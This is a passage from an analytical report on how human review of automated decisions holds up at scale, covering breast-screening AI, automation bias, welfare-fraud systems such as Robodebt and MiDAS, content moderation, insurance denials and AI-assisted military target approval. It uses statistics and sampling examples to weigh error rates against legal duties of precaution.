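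Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 57 percent, and screening would have missed only 20 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the AI group. The count of 20 leaves out any cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed, because the researchers had not yet followed the women to their next screening.

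### When the suggestion is wrong

The software in these studies was usually right. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when it is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

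| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists by almost half, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. The groups in the study were small, and a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same treatment.

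MASAI's good results are compatible with these bad ones. If a program were wrong 2 percent of the time and the very experienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, they would rate almost 82 percent of all scans correctly. At the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, they would rate 71 percent correctly. Good average results can therefore hide poor performance on the few cases where the software is wrong. This is a serious problem for target review, because catching the software's mistakes is a large part of the reviewer's job.

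AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers assessed scans alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71 to 39 percent. On healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked, they improved, correctly passing 39 percent instead of 21. The readers could dismiss a false alarm but were badly misled when no alarm appeared, a weakness that officials also suspected at Minab.

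### Whether a targeting staff could run such a trial

The Swedish researchers could show that reducing the number of readings was safe because they learned what happened to the women, counted the errors in both groups, worked in a fairly stable setting and had further tests to catch false alarms. Armed forces could create some of these conditions, but others are largely missing in war.

Doctors can examine tissue to find out whether a woman recalled after screening has cancer, and a cancer registry records which of the women sent home are later diagnosed with it. After an air strike, it may be impossible to establish whether a dead man was a fighter. If reviewers reject a target, they may never learn whether they were right. Buildings are easier to identify, and it was soon clear that the missiles at Minab had hit a school.

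A command could also test its reviewers on old files for which it later learned the answer, perhaps from captured documents. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used this approach to evaluate Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. But targets with known answers may be unlike the rest. A commander who appears in captured records is probably easier to identify than a suspected junior fighter.

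Counting errors depends partly on willingness, and both the Israeli and the American military could keep better records of their strikes. A randomised trial would be much harder to defend, because it would expose some people to attack after a shorter check so that researchers could see how many were civilians.

The command could instead run the shorter check alongside the full review and let only the full review decide. The British researchers ran Google's software in a similar way on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect the women's care. Comparing the two results would show how often the shorter check approves a target that the full review rejects, but it would miss errors common to both, such as those from relying on the same outdated database entry.

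MASAI used one version of one program and X-ray machines from a single manufacturer, so conditions stayed much the same throughout. But when the British researchers moved from old scans to live ones, the data had changed enough that the software's threshold needed recalibrating. England is now running a three-year, £10 million trial of AI-assisted screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

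Conditions change faster in war than in medical screening, partly in response to the software. Fighters who learn that a program tracks their phones can swap phones, whereas tumours don't adapt to screening software. Commanders may also lower the score threshold, as Israeli officers described, and a short check that is safe at one threshold may be unsafe at another. The MASAI trial took almost five years from its first participant to its final result, while American forces in the war on Iran struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

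Screening differs most from targeting in what follows a positive result. Of the 1,110 women whom doctors recalled in MASAI's AI group, 772 did not have cancer. If recall had meant surgery instead of more tests, surgeons would have operated on more than two healthy women for every woman with cancer. False alarms still cause anxiety and needless biopsies, and a missed cancer can kill, but doctors may still find it if the woman notices symptoms or attends the next screening. A command can do something like a recall before a strike, by watching a building for longer or looking for another source, but no test afterwards can undo a mistaken strike.

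MASAI also reduced human reading only for scans the software scored as low-risk, where doctors took no further action after a normal result. In Gaza, by the officers' accounts, the military reduced human review for people with high scores, whose approval as targets could lead to their deaths. Nominating software has already set aside most low-scoring people, so the files that reach a reviewer are more like the Swedish scans with a score of 10, which two radiologists read. A command that copied MASAI would therefore assign two reviewers to nearly every nomination. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations a day and 100 analysts who need an hour for each check, this would take 167 percent of the analysts' available time.

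## Content moderation, fraud detection and insurance claims: mass decisions with little human review

Online platforms, welfare agencies and insurers have often cut human review for decisions that go against the person concerned, such as removing a video, demanding money back or refusing to pay for a blood test. In this respect they resemble targeting more than breast screening does. Because the people affected could complain, there are figures on how often the decisions were wrong.

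### How platforms turn flags into removals

Software scores new posts on how likely they are to break a rule, and users report others. The platform may remove the highest-scoring posts automatically and send the rest to a queue for human moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it ranks posts for review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A death threat that thousands of people are sharing therefore comes before a spam link that nobody has opened.

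Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that Facebook's software and users flagged about three million items a day for about 15,000 moderators to review. That is 200 items each, or 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had conceded that moderators were wrong in more than one case in ten, which would mean at least 300,000 mistakes a day.

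Platforms audit their moderators by having a second person judge some of the same posts. The Verge reported in 2019 that one Facebook contractor checked 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions, with a target of 95 percent accuracy. Such an audit can expose a careless moderator, but an auditor who misreads slang the same way the moderator did will mark the wrong decision as right. An appeal brings in the person who wrote the post, who knows what it meant and wants to find the mistake.

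### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube normally has people check many of the videos its software flags. The company says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter because they break no rule. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home, YouTube considered limiting its software to the number of flags the remaining staff could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It instead let the software remove more videos without human review, and accepted that some removals would be wrong.

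From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Software first detected 95 percent of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 percent.

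The 161,000 reinstated videos are only 1.4 percent of the removals, but fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal. The true error rate could be far higher than 1.4 percent, since many people never appeal. It could also be far below the 50 percent found among appeals, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Reviewers clear millions of videos in an ordinary quarter, which suggests that appeals restored only a small part of what the missing reviewers would have kept up.

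That September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderators because the software had removed too much. YouTube had prepared for mistakes by putting extra staff on appeals. It also mostly did not issue strikes, the penalties that can cost a user their channel, for videos no person had reviewed. Over-removal was a defensible choice because a wrongly removed video could go back up with little lasting damage.

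The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures of this kind, including estimated error rates for their automated moderation. Platforms must also let users complain for free, and may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. The European Commission has reported that in roughly the first two years, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million (about 30 percent). As with YouTube, the error rate among unchallenged decisions could be very different.

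### Robodebt: from 20,000 checks a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australia ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Its software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

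Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her income across the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits and to owe money, even though she declared everything correctly.

The government had matched this data for years, but people used to check the results. According to the overview chapter from the royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs held five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only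 six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, because the expected savings depended on using few staff.

Early trials had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the software had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These counts include some people who had been overpaid and did owe money. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS.

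The errors came to light quickly, and by December 2016 newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such rulings. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers cited that report against critics for more than two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The government abandoned debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the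 Federal Court.

### MiDAS: the computer's fraud findings and the investigators'

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake, and later re-examined both the fully automatic cases and those in which people had been involved. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency laid off 400 staff, a third of its workforce, the year before it installed a $47 million system called MiDAS in 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what employers and claimants reported, and could decide that a claimant had committed fraud.

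In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS decided that claimants had committed fraud. The software sent each claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It found deliberate fraud if the claimant failed to answer within 10 or 14 days, or chose certain answers, even if they said they had not meant to mislead. It could not determine a claimant's intent. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a bill of $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

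A consulting company had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software proposed. But under the company's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have encouraged them to rubber-stamp its proposals.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last column is the product of the first two.

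| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93 percent, from an earlier, partial review. The agency said that in most reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the claimant was owed the money.

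The error rate was still 44 percent when an investigator took part, about half the rate without one, though the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of case. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published halfway through the agency's review of the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72 percent of the reversals to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, as Robodebt had done over longer periods. Staff could make fraud findings, but they used the same decision rules as the software, so their review was not an independent check and repeated many of the software's errors. Similarly, repeated reviews of the school at Minab kept the label from the same database.

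Lawsuits, a federal review and Congressman Sander Levin pushed the state to re-examine the cases, and it began refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement, given final approval in January 2024, covers only about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### The Dutch benefits scandal: a reviewer without reasons

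From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that non-Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised the score. A high score immediately suspended the family's payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had raised the score and so had very little to check.

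That civil servant was in the same position as a targeting analyst who receives a score but no reasons. The civil servant could ask the parents for more evidence, but often could not or would not say what was missing. The authorities also had to show that their new fraud methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves, which gave them a reason to seize money whether or not the accusation was right.

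Nobody has published an error rate for the program. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for redress, according to Staten-Generaal, and recognised victims received €40,400 on average. Eerste Kamer (2026) puts the total paid to them at more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

Only some of these people were victims of the software. Amnesty International says the scandal also grew out of harsh laws and a policy of treating small administrative mistakes as fraud, so a perfectly accurate program would not have prevented it. Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers, journalists and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm, but the authorities did not act for years. In July 2020 the data protection authority criticised the use of nationality, and that December a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government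 resigned the next month.

### Bank alerts: when the easy answer is no

Banks have the opposite default. Their software watches for signs of money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, the threshold above which American banks must report them. An analyst then reads the account history and either closes the alert or writes a report for the authorities. Industry estimates commonly put the share of alerts closed without a report at 90 percent or more.

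Backlogs are common. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found that HSBC's American bank had more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts. U.S. Bank avoided a visible backlog by limiting the number of alerts its software produced. The Justice Department said in 2018 that the bank had based these limits on staff numbers rather than risk. Employees tested transactions just below the cut-off and found many that should have been reported. The bank then stopped the tests. When it later rechecked some old transactions without the limits, it found 24,179 more alerts. These led to 2,121 reports on suspicious cases it had missed, so more than 90 percent of the extra alerts were false.

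A hurried bank analyst tends to close alerts, because closing one takes a line of text and reporting one takes a long form. If approving a target also took more work than rejecting it, overload would be less dangerous for civilians. But busy reviewers would reject more genuine targets, much as U.S. Bank missed money launderers, and commanders would have to accept that.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

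The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two were not on its list of accepted pairings, the software put the claim in a batch for one of the company's doctors to deny. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the company's doctors submitted denials 50 at a time without opening the patients' files.

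Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each took only 100 hours. Spending a minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full-time for the two months. A company of Cigna's size could presumably have afforded this. As with the unused minutes in Gaza, the short checks seem to have been more a choice than the result of too few reviewers. Cigna predicted in internal documents that only about 5 percent of patients would appeal one type of denial.

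Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology with no AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. But patients could still have to pay the bill. If the list is medically sound and a claim plainly doesn't match it, a doctor may have little to add, but a doctor who never opens the file can't find the unusual patient for whom the test made sense.

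Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. Some of the insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its use of PxDx, as the patients described it, kept that promise, but the judge did not accept the argument.

### What appeals find and whom they miss

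In the welfare cases, officials had promised savings or had to recover money, so a high number of findings looked like success. Israeli officers described similar pressure to propose a certain number of targets a day. The welfare agencies also treated silence as evidence of guilt, although people may not answer a letter because they have moved, don't understand it or no longer have the payslips. The law of war favors treating a person as a civilian when their status is in doubt, but a target has no chance to send in evidence or to explain to the analyst, for example, that software flagged him because his brother used to own his phone.

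Complaints and appeals exposed most of these failures, but they found only a small share of the errors. In Michigan, people appealed in 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period. The agency later went back through the files without waiting for complaints and reversed about 44,000 findings in cases where nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have uncovered only about one wrong finding in ten.

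A person killed in a strike cannot appeal, and the decision cannot be reversed. Relatives can report the death, as al-Rawi's family did after the American strike in al-Qaim, but they may not know what the military believed about the victim. It is hard to prove that a dead man was never a fighter, so a command that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will probably learn more about the bystanders it killed than about the people it mistook for fighters.

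Complaints also take time to change anything. Newspapers reported Robodebt's errors within about three months, but the government kept averaging incomes for almost three years more. In a campaign as fast as the one in Iran, a command that doesn't act on early reports within days will have struck most of its targets before it can correct a mistake that affects the whole list.

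## Approving targets by checking a sample

Before it strikes anyone, a command can estimate the error rate of a whole list of nominations by having staff thoroughly check a random sample. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli military did this with Lavender about two weeks into the Gaza war. Until then, officers had used its lists only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the software had selected, and found that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. The military disputes the officers' account.

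One source told Abraham the reasoning was that an officer might not know whether the machine was right about a particular person, but knew that "statistically it's fine".

### What a few hundred files can show

Abraham does not give the exact size of the sample. Suppose staff drew 300 names and confirmed 270 of them. A different 300 names would probably have given a slightly different result, and the usual 95 percent interval allows for this:

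0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) = 0.866 to 0.934

The software was therefore probably right about 86.6 to 93.4 percent of the people on the list, if staff chose the names at random and judged each case correctly. A sample of 300 names gives almost the same precision for a list of 37,000 as for one of 5,000. To halve the width of the interval, staff would have to check four times as many names.

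Finding no errors in a sample of 300 names would make an error rate well above 1 percent unlikely, but a list of 37,000 could still include about 370 wrong names. If 1 percent of the names on the list were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

At the reported error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 wrong names, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 if the sample was 300. The number of civilians killed could be lower or higher than 3,700. The 37,000 is the largest number of people the software marked at any one time, and the military did not strike all of them. The threshold may have been lower at that peak than when staff took the sample, and the check on the target's sex would have removed some of the errors. The 3,700 also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people's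 homes, including the homes of real fighters.

### What the average hides

If staff found 30 wrong names in the sample, they could delete those 30. About 3,670 wrong names would remain among the 36,700 people nobody had checked, and staff could not tell from the sample which names those were.

Errors may also cluster. Besides police and civil defence workers, Abraham's sources said, Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives and people with the same name and nickname as a militant. In this invented breakdown, the whole list is 90 percent accurate, but most of the police and civil defence workers on it are there by mistake:

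| Group | People on the list | Wrong names | Error rate | Expected number in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and civil defence workers | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 16 |
| Everyone else | 35,000 | 2,100 | 6% | 284 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% | 300 |

A commander who knew only the average would treat a traffic policeman as 90 percent likely to be a fighter. A commander who knew about the cluster could remove the whole group, which would eliminate 43 percent of the errors but also leave 400 real fighters off the list. With only about 16 of these people in the sample, though, staff could estimate the group's error rate only roughly. If 13 of the 16 were wrongly listed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 93 percent. Staff could miss a smaller group altogether. If 200 people were on the list because they shared a militant's name, about one sample in five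 would include none of them.

Measured accuracy also depends on what the checkers count as a mistake. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured this effect while looking for errors in medical notes written by AI software. They gave the same 1,295 suspected errors to AI reviewers under two instructions. The reviewers confirmed 9.3 percent of them when told to reject any suspicion they defensibly could, and 79 percent under a more lenient instruction. Under the strict instruction, the reviewers missed real mistakes. A doctor examined nine rejected cases that the reviewers had rated as important and judged all nine to be genuine errors.

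Staff checking Lavender would have faced a similar choice about how to count doubtful cases. Suppose 240 of the 300 people were clearly fighters, 30 clearly were not, and the evidence on the other 30 was inconclusive. The software's accuracy is 90 percent if the doubtful cases count as correct and 80 percent if they count as wrong. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so the lower figure is more relevant.

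It is also unclear what staff counted as a correct name. Abraham writes that the sample measured how well Lavender identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the 10 percent as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police. If the checkers used the same loose definition that reportedly shaped the training data, they would have counted some civilian employees as correctly identified.

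Finally, accuracy can change after staff take the sample. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when targets ran short, and in the earlier example such a change raised the error rate from 10 to 20 percent. A commander relying on a sample from before the change would still believe the error rate was 10 percent. One of Abraham's sources said people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, which could make the software less accurate even at a fixed threshold. Abraham describes only one sample, and Noah Sylvia of RUSI found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model during use.

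### Better ways to sample

Staff can learn more about a group that is likely to cause trouble by checking more of its members, a method called stratified sampling. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used it to check software that removes references to race and other personal details from documents in criminal cases. The researchers aimed to have a person read 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones, then corrected for the imbalance in the overall result.

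From the invented list above, staff could check 300 police and civil defence workers and 300 other people. This would give the first group's error rate to within about 4.5 percentage points and the second group's to within 2.7. To estimate the error rate for the whole list, staff would weight each group's rate by its share of the list, which gives the correct 10 percent. Pooling the 600 results without weighting would give 43 percent.

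Stratified sampling works only if staff know each person's group in advance. If the military had a reliable list of police officers, it could simply exclude them. But staff could divide the target list by things the software already records, such as a person's score or how recently a phone number changed hands.

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, a method called acceptance sampling. The buyer sets a limit on defects before inspecting anything, and if the sample exceeds it, the buyer rejects the batch or inspects every item. A command could set a similar rule, such as accepting a list only if a random sample of 300 names contains no more than eight errors. A list with a 5 percent error rate would pass about 3 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent error rate would almost never pass. A list with a 2 percent error rate would still fail about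 15 percent of the time, and staff would then have to check every name on it.

Lavender would have failed this test, with about 30 errors in a sample of 300. The 5 percent limit is arbitrary, but a command has to choose some limit before it sees the result. Otherwise, it can declare any error rate acceptable. Abraham's sources did not mention any error rate at which the military would have refused to use the lists. The comparison with factories is also imperfect, because a buyer who accepts a bad batch bears the loss and can usually get a refund, while here the people on the list bear the risk.

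Staff can often reach a decision before checking all 300 names. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditors testing whether software treats groups equally shuffle the cases and examine them one at a time until the evidence crosses a boundary fixed in advance. Under the eight-error rule, staff could stop at the ninth error, which would come after about 90 names on average if the error rate were 10 percent. They could not stop early just because the first 50 names looked good, since a bad list will sometimes start with a run of correct names.

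A single test also goes out of date, so the checking has to continue for as long as the command uses the software. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for banks that want software to approve or block payments without an analyst. Staff keep auditing a random share of the cases. The bank may automate a type of decision only while

upper estimate of the error rate + (possible worsening per day × average age of the audits in days) ≤ permitted error rate

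Suppose the permitted error rate is 5 percent, the audits give an upper estimate of 4 percent, and staff assume that the rate could rise by 0.2 percentage points a day. If the audits are three days old on average, the upper estimate for today is 4.6 percent and the software may continue. If they are six days old, it is 5.2 percent, and the cases go back to analysts until newer audits arrive. Staff have to assume some limit on how fast the rate changes, because Deng proves that without one, no number of past audits can guarantee today's error rate.

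Continuous audits use up part of the time that automation saves. Deng's tests used three sets of financial data and simulated audits, and made no allowance for worsening. The software could decide 67 to 84 percent of cases, but people still had to look at 24 to 46 percent because they also audited some of the cases the software had decided.

A command with 1,000 nominations a day and 100 analysts could audit 100 random files a day, at an hour each, using about 8 percent of the analysts' time. Collecting 300 results would take three days, and a command that lowered its threshold on the first day could strike many of the people this added before the audits showed a problem. Banks often learn from customers or investigators whether a payment was fraudulent, but a military auditor may only be able to study the same intelligence for longer. The audit would then measure how often the quick method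 agrees with a thorough one, not how often either is right.

### Whether a good average can satisfy the law

Israel's defenders argue that targets receive further review, not that a 90 percent average made individual checks unnecessary. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, write that the check Abraham's sources described is only a preliminary step, after which legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the proposed target in a "target room". They call the reported error rate and 20-second check alarming, if accurate, and want a separate approval and further expert checks for every target.

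A legal case for statistical approval would begin with the fact that soldiers never have complete certainty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that even a uniform is only a sign, though usually a very reliable one, that its wearer belongs to the enemy's forces. Where fighters wear no uniform, several weaker signs may together be reliable enough. The law sets no minimum percentage of certainty. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), the test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information actually or reasonably available. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post makes the broader point that the law permits mistakes in war if they are reasonable.

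Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to using statistical inference in place of the qualitative judgments the law requires. Philosophers have a similar dispute about courts. If 900 of the 1,000 spectators at a match climbed over the fence without paying, any one spectator is 90 percent likely to be guilty, but most people would not want a court to fine someone on that basis alone. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, defends the use of such evidence, which courts now see more often because of DNA profiling. Lavender's score is stronger evidence than the share of spectators who climbed the fence, because it draws on the person's own phone and contacts. The 90 percent accuracy figure from the sample check is much more like that share, since it is the same for everyone on the list.

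The objection is strongest when someone could easily have found out more. Unlike a court, which may have to decide on the evidence it has, an officer can often find out who now uses the phone. In Wolf's view, measuring the rate of false positives is the first precaution a command can take, and the others depend on it. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct it, the attacks may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. If the rate is lower, the command must still take any further precaution whose benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly argues that the duty to verify targets includes making sure the software is accurate and reliable.

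A command that knows its error rate can make a rough version of Wolf's comparison. Suppose analysts spend an hour on each of 1,000 nominations and catch 80 percent of the false positives. If 10 percent of the nominations are wrong, the analysts save 80 people from wrongful approval, spending 12.5 hours of work per person saved. If 1 percent are wrong, they save eight people, at 125 hours each. A command that has measured a 10 percent error rate would therefore struggle to argue that the extra check isn't worth the time. Human Rights Watch adds that a force can't excuse failing to take precautions by pointing to time pressure it deliberately created.

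Another problem with approving targets in advance is that a person's legal status can change before the strike. Sari (2026) argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at the moment they switch on an autonomous weapon. The same seems true of approving a list of names. A fighter who has since surrendered, or been wounded too badly to fight, is no longer a lawful target, even if the list was accurate when staff checked it.

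Defenders of statistical approval can reply that analysts make mistakes too. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must produce more false positives than people. If analysts working alone were wrong about 15 percent of their targets, requiring them to choose every target by hand would lead to more mistaken strikes than using Lavender at a 10 percent error rate, for the same number of strikes. But a command can have analysts remove names from the software's list. If they catch at least some of the mistakes, this produces fewer wrongful approvals in this example than either method alone.

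Nobody has published an error rate for Israel's older, slower process, so outsiders can't tell whether 10 percent was better or worse. The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald reported that an internal audit had found one language-processing tool, other than Lavender, less accurate than a human officer would have been. To compare the two methods, the military could have mixed the several hundred sampled names with names the software had not selected and given them all to analysts who could not see the scores. A fuller investigation of each person would then have shown which method made fewer mistakes.

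## Automated cross-checking of nominated targets

A command can use a random sample to estimate how many targets on a list are wrong, but not to identify which ones. Software can check every file, and it can compare 1,000 sets of coordinates with the no-strike list in seconds. A command could expand checks like this as fast as it expands nomination, but other parts of review need judgments that no record contains, and an automated check may repeat mistakes already in the file.

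### Checks that compare records

Software is best at checks that compare one record with another. For the grain warehouse in the earlier example, it could run all of these before an analyst opened the folder:

| Check | What the software compares | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | The target's location with the schools, hospitals and other sites on the list | A clinic that opened last month |
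| Duplicates | The target with every other target | One building under two names, with slightly different coordinates |
| Age of imagery | The date of the newest picture with a limit, such as 90 days | A recent picture that nobody has looked at |
| Conflicting coordinates | The positions given in different reports | Several reports that copied the same wrong position |
| Civilian use | The location with public maps, business listings and social media | A village school that has never appeared online |

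Palantir's Collateral Concern Check already makes some of these comparisons, and the commander decides how many times it runs between nomination and strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A second run shortly before the strike could detect that a family had moved in since the first, if someone had updated the data.

According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that an automatic comparison with services like Google Maps would flag sites like the school at Minab for a person to examine. Gizmodo cites Evan Hill, a Washington Post reporter, who noted that the school's colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years.

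Software can only cross-check records it can access. The Decoder reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. Connecting them may help more than improving the software.

Public data can also be wrong, and an enemy can falsify it, for example by listing an ammunition depot as a school. A match with a public map is therefore a good reason for a person to review the target, but not for software to delete it.

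### Checks that need judgment

Software can count the lorries outside a warehouse, but the picture doesn't show whether they carry rockets or grain. Software also misidentifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do much better, but recognising every lorry would still not be enough to establish what the building was for.

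Whether the building is a lawful target also depends on its role in the war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, sets out the two conditions in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries enemy supplies meets the first condition. But destroying it may offer no advantage if the commander's own troops need to cross it soon, and the software can't account for that unless someone has entered their plan to cross.

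Proportionality is even harder to check automatically. The rule prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that twelve people are in the building, but the treaty gives no formula for weighing twelve lives against a supply depot. A commander could set a limit in advance for the software to apply, but would then be deciding how many deaths were acceptable before seeing the target.

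Automation can still reduce the workload of the people who make these judgments. In the earlier example, ten lawyers needed ten minutes per legal review and could handle 720 files a day. If software that assembled the evidence cut each review to six minutes, they could handle 1,200, enough for the 1,000 nominations that had overwhelmed them. But if the command's nominating software then produced 5,000 targets a day, the lawyers would again fall far behind.

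### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

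These changes partly reverse the usual order of work. Albergotti reported that reviewers who noticed an anomaly commonly sent the target for further analysis by computer vision. Maven can now flag an inconsistency that no reviewer has noticed.

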